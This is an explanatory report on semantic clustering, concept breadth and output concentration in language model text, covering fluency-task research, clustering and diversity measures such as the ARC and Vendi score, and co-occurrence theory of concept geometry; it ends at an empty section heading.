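# Semantic clustering and concept breadth in language model generation

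## What semantic clustering and concept breadth mean

Semantic clustering is the tendency of related concepts to appear next to each other in a text. Concept breadth is the range of different concepts a text covers. Both terms apply to people as well as to language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models produce text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from large bodies of writing. Their output often stays inside a small group of associated ideas, and it can do so in three ways.

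When a language model lists animals, it names related ones together. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked five small open models to name as many different animals as they could. One list from Google's Gemma-2-9B begins with lion, tiger and bear, continues with other large land mammals such as elephant and gorilla, then moves to dolphin, whale and shark, then to snake, lizard and turtle, and reaches dog only after some birds. A semantic cluster is a run of consecutive items from one category, such as the three sea creatures. A switch is a step to an item that shares no category with the one before it. The categories overlap. An alligator is both a reptile and a water animal, so a list can go from lizard to alligator to shark without a switch.

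A prompt can also pull an answer towards a concept unrelated to the question. When OpenAI's GPT-4o completed a sentence about the favourite food of a man who likes koalas, it wrote "eucalyptus leaves". For the job of a man who likes yellow, it wrote "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage. They detected it by comparing each answer with the answer to a control prompt that omits the koalas or the colour.

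Output concentration is this report's term for the sameness of many answers to one prompt. Researchers also call it homogeneity, convergence, mode collapse or diversity collapse. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and most of the answers compared time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of that paper's analysis but also found the river in 604 of 750 answers from 15 newer models.

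A single list is enough to detect clustering, because clustering concerns the order of items within an answer. Detecting leakage requires comparing the answer with one from a second prompt that omits the irrelevant concept. Detecting concentration requires many answers to the same prompt, because any one of them may look good by itself.

One of these patterns can occur without the others. Shuffling the Gemma list would break up the clusters without changing which animals it covers. A model that answered "pizza" whatever animal the man liked would show complete concentration and no leakage. In tests by Gonen and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave bamboo as the favourite food of someone who likes pandas and cheese for someone who likes mice. Leakage occurred in both answers and made them more varied across the two prompts.

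Measurements on animal lists separate clustering from breadth in the same way. In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026) compared lists from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's lists had the shortest average step in meaning with each new item, though the difference from GPT-4o was not statistically reliable. The items in GPT-4o's lists were closer to their list's average meaning than the items in Claude's were, and that difference was reliable. Short steps therefore don't guarantee a narrow list, because many short steps in one direction can add up to a large distance.

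### How a language model produces text

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token from these next-token probabilities and appends it to the text, and then the computation repeats. Drawing the token is called sampling, and two settings affect it.

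Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives river 0.62, thief 0.30, weaver 0.06 and candle 0.02 after "Time is a". At temperature 0.5, river rises to 0.80. At temperature 2, river falls to 0.46 and candle rises to 0.08. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token.

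Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* at 0.9, only river and thief remain in the example, with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, so weaver and candle cannot be sampled. Jiang and colleagues sampled their time metaphors at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and Schaeffer and colleagues used the same settings except with one provider. Some of the narrowness in such counts may therefore come from the sampling rule rather than the model's probabilities.

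The standard architecture for large language models, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce it, is the transformer. It is a stack of layers; Gemma-2-9B has 42. A vector, that is, a list of numbers, runs through the stack at each token position, and every layer adds its result to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains two kinds of computation:

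- Attention brings information from earlier token positions into the current one, which is how "koalas" can affect the word that follows "food is".
- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

The model computes its next-token probabilities from the state of the residual stream after the last layer.

Researchers also use vectors to compare meanings from outside the model. An embedding is a vector that represents a word or a longer text. Related meanings have embeddings that are close together, so "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "airplane". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, as the embeddings of unrelated meanings ideally are.

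A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text. Developers usually train it further to produce a post-trained model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example answers to prompts. Preference training raises the probability of answers that people or other models preferred over alternatives. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers with a reward and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

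The training stages are easy to see in the open OLMo 3 models because their developers release intermediate versions. In examples from *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter version compares time to a river after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and in its final form. One answer per stage is only an illustration and isn't enough to show which stage, if any, caused the narrowing.

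### Where the idea of clustering comes from

Psychologists described clustering in people long before language models existed. They mainly use the semantic fluency task, in which a person names as many members of a category, usually animals, as possible in one or a few minutes. Bousfield and Sedgewick reported in 1944 that people produce words in bursts of related items, with pauses in between. Clinicians later adopted the task to study memory in patients with dementia, at first mostly by counting the words.

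Troyer, Moscovitch and Winocur (1997), in *Clustering and switching as two components of verbal fluency*, proposed that two abilities underlie that count. Clustering is producing words within a subcategory, and switching is shifting from one subcategory to another. In their first experiment, with 54 older and 41 younger adults, both measures rose with the number of words a person produced on the semantic task. The younger adults produced more words on that task and switched more often. On a phonemic version, where words must share a sound or letter rather than a meaning, switching tracked the word count more closely than clustering did, and the older adults produced larger clusters. In a second experiment, 22 young adults did another task at the same time, which reduced switching only on the phonemic version.

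The authors concluded that the two components can vary independently, and they linked switching to the frontal lobes. Much of the evidence for this independence comes from the phonemic task, and the evidence is weaker for lists of animals, the kind that researchers now collect from models. The coding scheme is still in use. It has 22 overlapping animal categories, including African animals, water animals and beasts of burden, and an extended version supplied the categories for the Gemma list.

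The scheme marks where a switch happens but doesn't explain why. *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory* (Hills, Jones and Todd, 2012) borrows an explanation from ecology. An animal that feeds on berries finds them in patches, and each patch yields less the longer the animal stays. The marginal value theorem (Charnov, 1976) gives the best time to leave, which is when the current patch yields less than the average expected elsewhere. That average includes travel time between patches, so the animal should stay longer when patches are far apart. The paper applies this to memory by treating a group of similar animals as a patch and the speed of recall as the yield.

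They tested this on 141 students, who typed an average of 36.8 animal names each in three minutes. They measured similarity with word vectors computed from 400 million words of Wikipedia. Words get similar vectors if they often occur together, like "bee" and "honey", or in similar surroundings, like "bee" and "wasp". Similarity between consecutive animals dropped where the coding scheme marked a switch. The last word before a switch also had fewer closely similar words left to name than the first word after it, as expected if people leave a patch when it runs out.

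The timing also fitted the theorem, which predicts that people leave a patch when the interval between words reaches their overall average. The first word in a new patch took longer than a person's average, the second took less, and the intervals then lengthened again towards the next switch. For 132 of the 141 students, the interval just before a switch did not differ significantly from their average. This is weak support, since a noisy measurement would produce the same result. Stronger evidence is that students whose last interval in a patch was further from their average, in either direction, named fewer animals, about five fewer for each second of difference.

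Hills and colleagues also built a model of the search. Within a patch, the previous word is the cue for the next, and similar words are more likely to follow. At a switch, the model drops that cue and relies on how common a word is. In the sequence dog, cat, hamster, horse, the last word comes up because it is common, although a horse is not much like a hamster. When the coding scheme set the switch points, this model fit 85 of the 141 students better than one that used both cues throughout. The median gain in fit was small, and the switch points came from the same lists that the model was meant to explain.

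A simpler process can produce the same pattern. In *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015) simulated a walker that hops at random between associated words, with no rule for leaving a group. They counted the hops it took to reach each new animal. Once the walker has visited most of a group, it keeps landing on animals it has already named, so it takes more hops to reach a new one, which produces a pause before it switches groups. The walk did not reproduce human timing on the word vectors of Hills and colleagues, but it did on a network built from people's word associations, where related animals lie close together.

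*Hidden Processes in Structural Representations* (Jones, Hills and Todd, 2015) answered this challenge. According to *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency* (Heineman, Koenen and Varma, 2024), part of the answer was that the association data may already contain the cue that the random walk is supposed to do without. Heineman and colleagues found that both accounts predict the same pattern at switches. The uncertainty of a Llama 2 chat model reading the human lists also predicted this pattern, rising where people changed category. Well-timed switches therefore do not identify the process behind them. A clustered list from a language model is ambiguous in the same way, and finding out whether anything like foraging happens inside the network would require measuring its internal states.

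### Concept breadth

Concept breadth has no agreed definition, whereas clustering has a standard task and a coding scheme. Researchers measure related quantities under names such as diversity, dispersion and homogeneity. The working definition here is how many distinct concepts or domains an output or set of outputs covers, and how evenly it covers them.

The time metaphors show why concept breadth should account for evenness. Schaeffer and colleagues had another language model label what each of their 750 answers compared time to, and it found 37 different things, including a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The river appears in 80.5% of the answers and the sculptor, the next most common, in 18.4%, so the count of 37 overstates the breadth. The effective number, the number of equally common comparisons that would give the same variety, is about 6.2.

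It also matters whether metaphors are counted within an answer or across answers. Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors, and most of those came from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in these answers. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number falls to 1.86, and the metaphor is nearly always the river.

Breadth does not depend on the order of the concepts. A list of twenty animals followed by twenty tools covers two domains evenly but switches between them only once. Cross-domain mixing is how often neighbouring items, or ideas combined in one sentence or invention, come from different domains, compared with chance.

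## How clustering, breadth and cross-domain mixing are measured

The list lion, zebra, elephant, shark, whale, dog, cat contains three African animals, two sea animals and two pets. Researchers can measure such a list by giving each item a category and counting, or by computing distances between the items' embeddings. Counts are easy to interpret but depend on the choice of categories. Distances don't require categories, but they depend on the embedding model and sometimes on the length of the list.

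### Counting categories

The simplest measure of clustering is the number of switches between categories, as in *Clustering and switching as two components of verbal fluency*. The list has six steps and two switches, from elephant to shark and from whale to dog. Two is low for six steps, but the raw count doesn't show how low, because it depends on list length and category sizes.

Breadth depends only on the shares of the categories. The effective number of categories is exp(*H*), where *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* is the Shannon entropy of the shares *pᵢ*. The list's shares are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, which give an entropy of 1.08 and an effective number of 2.94, so it is almost as broad as a list with three equally common categories. With five African animals, one sea animal and one pet, the effective number would be 2.2.

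A measure that corrects the switch count for chance comes from research on free recall, in which people study some words and then repeat as many as they can in any order. People tend to recall words from one category together, even if the study list scattered them. Roenker, Thompson and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of measures for the estimation of clustering in free recall*, proposed the adjusted ratio of clustering (ARC) because irrelevant features of the recall made it hard to compare people or experiments. Senkova and Otani (2012), in *Category clustering calculator for free recall*, give the formula as

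ARC = (*R* − *E*) / (max − *E*)

*R* is the number of neighbouring pairs from the same category, *E* is the average number of such pairs in a random order, and max is the largest number possible. A list of *n* items from *c* categories must change category at least *c* − 1 times in its *n* − 1 steps, so max is *n* − *c*. In a random order, the probability that two neighbours both come from a given category of *nᵢ* items is *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)). Summing this over all categories and steps gives *E* = Σ *nᵢ*²/*n* − 1.

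For the seven animals, *R* is 4, max is 7 − 3 = 4, and *E* is 17/7 − 1 = 1.43. The ARC is therefore 1, the highest possible value. A value of 0 would mean that related animals are neighbours only as often as in a random order.

The correction can separate two lists that have the same proportion of within-category steps. Senkova and Otani tested their calculator on invented data in which one participant recalls nine words and another recalls 17, both from four categories. Each stays within a category on three eighths of the steps, but the ARC is 0.38 for the shorter list and 0.24 for the longer one. The shorter list is closer to its maximum, with three within-category steps out of a possible five, compared with six out of a possible 13 for the longer list.

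The same counts can measure cross-domain mixing. A random order of the seven animals has 6 − 1.43 = 4.57 switches on average. The actual order has two, which is 0.44 times that number, so it mixes domains less than half as often as a random order would. For metaphors or inventions that combine two ideas, a researcher can count the combinations that cross domains and divide by the average count when the ideas are paired at random.

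Reordering the animals as lion, shark, dog, zebra, whale, cat, elephant shows which scores depend on order:

| Measure | Grouped order | Alternating order |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in six steps | 2 | 6 |
| Adjusted ratio of clustering | 1 | −0.56 |
| Switches divided by chance level | 0.44 | 1.31 |
| Effective number of categories | 2.94 | 2.94 |

An evaluation that reports only the effective number would give the two orders the same score, although the grouped order mixes its domains as little as possible.

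The lowest possible ARC differs from list to list, so two lists that both score −0.56 may not be equally mixed. The ARC is also undefined for the narrowest lists the coding allows, such as a list of only sea animals. When all the items belong to one category, max and *E* are equal and the formula divides zero by zero.

### Choosing the categories

All of these scores depend on the category scheme. If a researcher codes the same seven animals, in the same order, as mammals and fish, the shark is the only fish and the effective number falls from 2.94 to 1.51. The ARC falls from 1 to −0.4 because the shark now interrupts a run of mammals, while a random order would often put it at one end.

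Items that belong to several categories, like the alligator, also affect the number of switches, because schemes with more overlap produce fewer of them. The formula for *E* assumes one category per item, so when categories overlap, the researcher has to estimate the chance level by shuffling the list many times and recounting after each shuffle.

People's groupings don't always follow a standard taxonomy either. *Exploring Semantic Spaces for Detecting Clustering and Switching in Verbal Fluency* (Alaçam, Schüz and colleagues, 2022) includes a list of hobbies that moves from sports to music to model railways, and later to knitting and sewing. WordNet, a large database of word relations, would help little in coding this list, because its only direct entry under the most common sense of "hobby" is speleology, the study of caves.

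One alternative is to derive a separate scheme for each list. *Context-Aware Automatic Coding of Category Fluency Using LLMs* gives a language model each human list from Hills and colleagues' data and groups the animals by the model's attention patterns. People slowed down up to 30% more at the boundaries between these groups than at the boundaries in the fixed scheme, which suggests that the derived groups are closer to the ones people used. This check doesn't work for a language model's own lists, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token and doesn't pause as a person does when searching memory.

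Another method marks a switch wherever the cosine similarity between neighbouring items falls below a threshold. Alaçam and colleagues compared this method with human coding on 960 German lists from 100 people, covering ten categories. They tried two thresholds, the median similarity and the 25th percentile, each computed either for one category or for the whole dataset. Separate thresholds for each category suited the data better than a single one.

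A threshold is hard to choose because switches are much more common in some categories than in others. The annotators marked a switch at about 26% of the steps in lists of countries and about 72% in lists of occupations, as calculated from average list lengths and switch counts. A threshold at a category's median similarity marks half of the steps as switches whatever the lists contain, which is too many for countries and too few for occupations. The number of switches then mostly reflects the threshold, so a researcher needs some human coding to set it.

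The human coding is an imperfect standard because most categories reflect one person's judgement. Five annotators divided 24 original categories between them, taking four or five each.

### Distances along a list

Embeddings can also measure a list without dividing it into clusters. Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026), in *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, treat a list as a path through embedding space. If *xₜ* is the point for item *t*, then

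distance to next = 1 − cos(*xₜ*, *xₜ₊₁*)

The average over all the steps is low when neighbours are related, so it measures clustering without category labels. For breadth they use

distance to centroid = 1 − cos(*xₜ*, *c*)

where *c* is the average of the embeddings of the different items. A high average means that the items are spread out around their common centre.

One distance can be small when the other is large. When 274 American undergraduates listed words for one minute per category, their animal lists had the shortest steps but were the most spread out around their centre. Their swear word lists had the longest steps and were the least spread out.

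These scores depend on how the researcher computes the points. Toro-Hernández and colleagues use cumulative embeddings, in which each point represents the whole list so far. If the list begins with "cat" and "dog", the second point is the embedding of "cat dog". They chose this because people have to remember what they have already said. But one more word changes a long list only slightly, so later steps tend to be shorter.

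As a simplified example of this effect, suppose that the embedding of a list is the average of its items' embeddings and that all the items are unrelated. The average step is then 0.117 in a list of ten items and 0.073 in a list of twenty, although neighbouring items are equally unrelated in both. If each item were embedded separately, the average step would be 1 in both lists.

Toro-Hernández and colleagues describe the average step as independent of list length, but in this calculation it isn't. This matters for their finding that people with Parkinson's disease or a form of frontotemporal dementia took longer steps than healthy people when listing the properties of things such as a duck or a house. List lengths in that dataset varied widely, with a mean of 19.5 and a standard deviation of 12.4. If the patients produced shorter lists, part of the difference could come from list length alone.

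Paris-Colombo and colleagues reduced this problem in their comparison of people and models. They drew each model list's target length from the lengths of the human lists. They used cumulative embeddings only for the steps and computed the distance to the centroid from separate item embeddings.

Both papers also report an entropy of the step sizes and interpret it as the unpredictability of the search. The calculation marks each step as above or below the list's median step and takes the entropy of the two shares. Both shares are close to 50% in any list without many ties, because a median splits the steps in half, so the entropy is close to its maximum of one bit. The order of the steps does not affect it. The papers also normalise the result by the number of steps, which may make it depend on list length again. Group differences in this score are therefore weak evidence about how predictable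 a search is.

The choice of embedding model matters more for locating individual switches than for comparing groups. Toro-Hernández and colleagues found similar group differences with embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Qwen. Alaçam and colleagues found large differences between embeddings when they tried to locate individual switches. ConceptNet embeddings, which add taxonomic relations to text statistics, matched the human coding much better than GloVe, fastText or BERT, which learn from text alone. An average over many lists can tolerate errors in individual similarities, but locating a switch depends on a single similarity. Agreement between embedding models doesn't rule out a shared error, since most of them learn from similar text.

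### Comparing whole answers

To measure how alike several answers are, researchers usually start with the mean pairwise cosine similarity. They embed each of *n* answers, compute the cosine for all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and take the average. Subtracting this average from 1 gives the mean pairwise distance. The Divergent Association Task, in which people name words that are as unrelated as possible, uses an average distance of this kind as its score.

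The mean distance between answers becomes less informative as variety increases. If a large set of answers divides equally among four unrelated ideas, the mean distance is about 0.75. Doubling the number of ideas to eight raises it only to about 0.88.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that would double. It extends the effective number to answers that are partly similar. The similarities between all pairs of answers form an *n* × *n* matrix *K*, with 1 on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ*ᵢ* of *K*/*n* are *n* numbers that are never negative and sum to 1, and they take the place of the category shares:

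Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ*ᵢ* ln λ*ᵢ*)

For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. At a similarity of 0.8 they are 0.9 and 0.1, so the two answers count as about 1.38 distinct answers. Identical answers count as one and unrelated answers as two. If the similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories, the Vendi score of the seven animals is 2.94, the same as the effective number of categories.

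The Vendi score can also distinguish sets that have the same mean similarity. Suppose two items have similarity 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. A set of two red circles and two blue squares has a mean pairwise similarity of 1/3, and so does a set of one red circle, one red square, one blue circle and one blue square. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second, which contains every combination of shape and colour.

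The order of the answers does not affect either measure, so neither can detect clustering within a list. The Vendi score also depends on the number of answers. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, two answers score 1.38, 16 answers score 2.69 and 50 answers score 3.52. Comparing models therefore requires the same number of answers from each.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores with an adjustable order *q*, which sets how much rare answers count. Lower orders give them more weight, and the ordinary Vendi score has order 1. Suppose 46 of 50 metaphors name a river, the other four each name something different, and the five ideas are completely unrelated. The score is 2.33 at order 0.5, 1.48 at order 1 and 1.09 at infinite order. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they are sensitive to rare items, and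 infinite order for detecting duplicates.

Reasonable measures of diversity can rank topics in opposite ways. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors about twelve topics, time was the least diverse topic by mean similarity within each model but among the most diverse by effective rank, an entropy-based count of the directions in which the embeddings vary. The metaphors about time lie close together, but the small differences between them point in many directions. Mean similarity is more relevant to output concentration because it reflects how close the outputs are.

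Measuring only lexical variety can make texts with similar content look diverse. A common measure of lexical variety divides the number of different word sequences in a text by the total number. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a length-corrected version of this measure with the mean pairwise distance between embeddings. The study sampled 16 stories per writing prompt from the OLMo 3 base model and from a version trained to reason before answering. Lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the mean distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

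Texts with close embeddings can still differ in content. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects whether two texts contradict each other, and still found more contradiction than agreement between the reasoning version's stories. These stories may share a style and a type of plot but differ in what happens.

Differences between answers aren't always desirable, since wrong answers can differ in many ways. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between correct answers alone.

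### Choosing a comparison set

A similarity score means little without a baseline. In their re-analysis of the data behind *Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts. The median was 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme compared with 0.11 but only moderately high compared with 0.70.

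Answers to one prompt share a topic, a language, some vocabulary and often a format, all of which raise their embedding similarity. Comparing them with answers to other prompts mostly shows that the model stayed on topic. Under the Vendi score, two answers with a similarity of 0.7 count as only 1.53 distinct answers, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. An embedding-based score like this therefore can't be read directly as a number of ideas.

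Schaeffer and colleagues identified pairs of answers with different ideas in two ways. For 15 prompts, they had a language model label each answer with one core idea. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups. The labels are more independent because the grouping uses the same embeddings as the similarity score. Many pairs with different ideas were still very similar, with scores above 0.8 for 20% of the pairs identified by labels and 32% of those identified by grouping.

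The order of a list should be compared with the same list shuffled, because a model's list can have short steps either when neighbouring animals are related or when all of its animals are alike. If shuffling makes the average step longer, the original order was clustered, and if the average stays the same, the short steps come from the narrow choice of animals. The *E* in the ARC formula is the equivalent baseline for category counts. Leak-Rate, a measure of semantic leakage, instead compares the model's answer with its answer to a control prompt.

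Testing whether a model is narrower than people requires human answers to the same prompts. Shuffled lists and answers with different ideas can't show this. The river is an old human metaphor for time, so its frequent appearance in a model's answers could reflect human habits rather than a failure of the model. Model answers may also share phrasing that makes them more similar even when their ideas differ.

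Human answers are hard to compare with a model's. Paris-Colombo and colleagues took their human lists from a database published in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The people had three minutes and answered as themselves, while the models had no time limit and played people in 30 occupations to make the lists more varied. Newly collected answers may come from chatbots. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced human answers to three prompts but left them out of their analysis because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

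## How word co-occurrence in text produces clusters of concepts

Texts that mention sharks are more likely to mention whales than office furniture. A system that learns to predict words can use this regularity, for example by giving similar vectors to words that occur together. The groups of related concepts in a model's output may therefore come from words that occur together in its training text. The theory behind this is most complete for simple word embeddings, which depend directly on counts of word pairs.

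### From word counts to coordinates

Common words often appear near each other by chance, so a raw count of shared appearances is a poor measure of how related two words are. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. Let *Pᵢ* and *Pⱼ* be the proportions of the text that two words make up, and let *Pᵢⱼ* be the proportion of nearby word pairs that consist of these two words. Then

PMI = ln(*Pᵢⱼ* / (*Pᵢ* *Pⱼ*))

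The product *Pᵢ* *Pⱼ* is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose "shark" and "whale" each make up one word in a thousand. By chance, one word pair in a million would be "shark" and "whale". If five in a million are, the ratio of observed to expected pairs is 5 and the PMI is 1.61. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use a closely related quantity, the normalised co-occurrence

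*M\*ᵢⱼ* = (*Pᵢⱼ* − *Pᵢ* *Pⱼ*) / (½(*Pᵢⱼ* + *Pᵢ* *Pⱼ*))

This measure ranks word pairs in the same order as PMI and nearly equals PMI when the ratio is close to 1, but it always lies between −2 and 2. For the shark and the whale, it is (5 − 1)/3 = 1.33.

The co-occurrence values for all pairs of words form a square matrix, and its eigenvectors provide the coordinates of the embeddings. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word. Multiplying any such list by the matrix replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, where the weights are that word's co-occurrence values. Multiplying an eigenvector only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate along an eigenvector is its number in the list times the square root of the eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with large eigenvalues spread the words out the most.

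Word2vec, a 2013 method, learns word vectors by predicting which words appear near each other. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that its training objective pushes the dot product of two words' vectors towards their PMI minus a constant. Karkada and colleagues later showed that a simplified version of word2vec pushes this product towards the words' normalised co-occurrence instead. If the vectors have *d* dimensions, training this version keeps only the *d* eigenvectors of the normalised co-occurrence matrix with the largest positive eigenvalues.

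### From a tree of concepts to eigenvectors

Nava and Wyart apply this to categories. They take the "is a" relations in WordNet, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, and measure the distance between two words by counting the links between them. Their main assumption is that average co-occurrence depends only on this distance and falls as the distance grows.

They checked it on English Wikipedia from November 2023. They counted pairs of WordNet nouns up to 16 positions apart, after removing all other words, and gave closer pairs more weight. For the comparison with the tree they kept 11,735 nouns, each matched to a single meaning. The average co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance *d*, and the fitted curve is

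*f*(*d*) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 *d*)

Solving the definition of *M\** for the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence shows how small most of these effects are:

| Distance | Example | Fitted *M\** | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flower, plant | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | flower, tree | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | flower, animal | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | flower, bird | 0.014 | 1.01 |

These figures are averages over many words at each distance, not measurements of the example pairs. Two kinds of plant would occur together only 18% more often than by chance, but the signal is still usable because it is consistent across many pairs.

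Two theorems describe the eigenvectors for an idealised tree in which every word above the lowest level has exactly two subcategories. The first requires only that co-occurrence depends on distance. Each eigenvector can then be chosen so that it either has the same value for all words at the same level, and so reflects only how general a word is, or contrasts the two sides of a single branching point and is zero everywhere else.

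The second theorem adds the condition that co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. The largest eigenvalue then belongs to an eigenvector in which all the words have the same sign. The main contrast at a higher branching point has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the main contrast at a lower one. Broad distinctions, such as plants versus animals, therefore come before finer ones, such as birds versus fish.

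### A worked example with seven words

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theorems with a small tree of seven concepts: organism branches into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. The fitted curve gives every entry of the seven-by-seven matrix, so the eigenvalues can be worked out by hand.

The contrast between flower and tree is the simplest. Give flower the number 1, tree −1 and the other five words 0. Every other word is equally far from flower and tree, so their contributions to it cancel and it stays at 0. The new number for flower is

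*f*(0) − *f*(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

Tree becomes −1.80, so the list has only been multiplied by 1.80, which is its eigenvalue. The contrast between bird and fish has the same eigenvalue because its distances are the same.

For plants against animals, give plant the number *a* and both flower and tree the number *b*. Animal gets −*a*, bird and fish get −*b*, and organism gets 0. After multiplication, the new numbers are

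plant: *a f*(0) + 2*b f*(1) − *a f*(2) − 2*b f*(3) = 1.801*a* + 1.047*b*

flower: *a f*(1) + *b f*(0) + *b f*(2) − *a f*(3) − 2*b f*(4) = 0.524*a* + 2.105*b*

In an eigenvector these must equal λ*a* and λ*b* for the same eigenvalue λ. Eliminating *a* and *b* leaves

(λ − 1.801)(λ − 2.105) = 1.047 × 0.524

The larger solution is λ = 2.71, with *b* = 0.87*a*. Plant, flower and tree are positive in this eigenvector, and animal, bird and fish are negative.

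The broad contrast has the larger eigenvalue because more words contribute to it. If the tree ended at plant and animal, the contrast between them would have an eigenvalue of *f*(0) − *f*(2) = 1.80, the same as for flower and tree. The four more specific words raise it to 2.71 because each co-occurs more with words on its own side of the contrast than with words on the other side.

The same method gives all seven eigenvalues:

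| Eigenvalue | Words with opposite signs |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | None; all seven have the same sign |
| 2.71 | plant, flower, tree / animal, bird, fish |
| 1.80 | flower / tree |
| 1.80 | bird / fish |
| 1.73 | organism, and weakly plant and animal / flower, tree, bird, fish |
| 1.20 | plant, bird, fish / animal, flower, tree |
| 1.06 | plant, animal / organism, flower, tree, bird, fish |

Reducing the number of dimensions in an embedding can tighten its clusters and turn a slight statistical preference into a sharp division between groups. With all seven dimensions, the cosine similarity between flower and tree is *f*(2)/*f*(0), or 0.085, and between flower and bird it is 0.007. A two-dimensional embedding keeps only the first two eigenvectors, in which flower and tree have identical values, so their similarity rises to 1, while the similarity between flower and bird falls to −0.18.

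### Tests in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B

Real co-occurrence is noisier than the fitted curve, so Nava and Wyart tested whether actual groups of words follow the predicted pattern. They sampled 15-word trees with three levels of branching from WordNet. Only 21 starting words had enough suitable descendants, and the study used up to 5,000 trees for each. They built the word2vec embeddings directly from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of the Wikipedia matrix instead of training a network.

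For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the top *k* eigenvectors of the real similarities with the space spanned by the top *k* from the theory. They compared spaces because individual eigenvectors are not always well defined. In the seven-word tree, for example, any mixture of the flower–tree and bird–fish contrasts is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The score is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages *k*/15 for a random space.

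The embeddings matched the theory better than two shuffled controls did. One control assigned vectors to words at random across the whole vocabulary, and the other only rearranged the 15 vectors within each tree. Since the second control kept the same vectors in each tree, the embeddings' better match shows that each word's position in the tree matters, not just the choice of words. With seven-word trees, 144 starting words qualified, and the embeddings matched the theory better than the second control did for most of them.

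This first test is not fully independent, because the fitted curve and the embeddings both come from the same Wikipedia counts. It does show that individual trees resemble the average, which was not guaranteed. A language model provides a stronger test, since its vectors come from a different training process and different text.

Nava and Wyart examined the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. Unembeddings are output vectors, one for each of the 256,128 tokens in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its unembedding by the final state of the residual stream. The unembeddings matched the predicted pattern better than both controls. In the organism tree, the first eigenvector had a consistent sign and the next eigenvectors separated the branches, as the theory predicts.

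The match was much weaker inside the network. When the researchers gave Gemma 2B or Llama 3.2 1B a single word such as "Cat" and measured the residual stream at the middle layer, the match was still better than in the controls, but by a smaller margin. They tried only one layer and one way of presenting the words, so other layers might match better. So far, the theory is well supported for the vectors a model uses to choose output words, but has only limited support for its intermediate states.

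Embeddings built from the fitted curve alone approximately reproduce a similar arrangement in language models, which Park and colleagues had explained by the function it could serve. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce the arrangement. The experiments don't show that it is the only cause in Gemma, because nobody retrained the model on text with altered co-occurrence. Sentences that state the categories outright, such as "an owl is a bird", could also contribute.

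A WordNet tree also leaves out many of the groups that appear in lists of animals. Lions and zebras belong to different branches of the mammals, but texts about African wildlife mention both, and African animals are a category in the standard coding scheme. The theory treats such a pair as noise around the average for its distance in the tree. The co-occurrence matrix does not separate this noise from the tree structure, so embeddings built from it can place lions near zebras as well as near other cats.

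### From word pairs to next-token prediction

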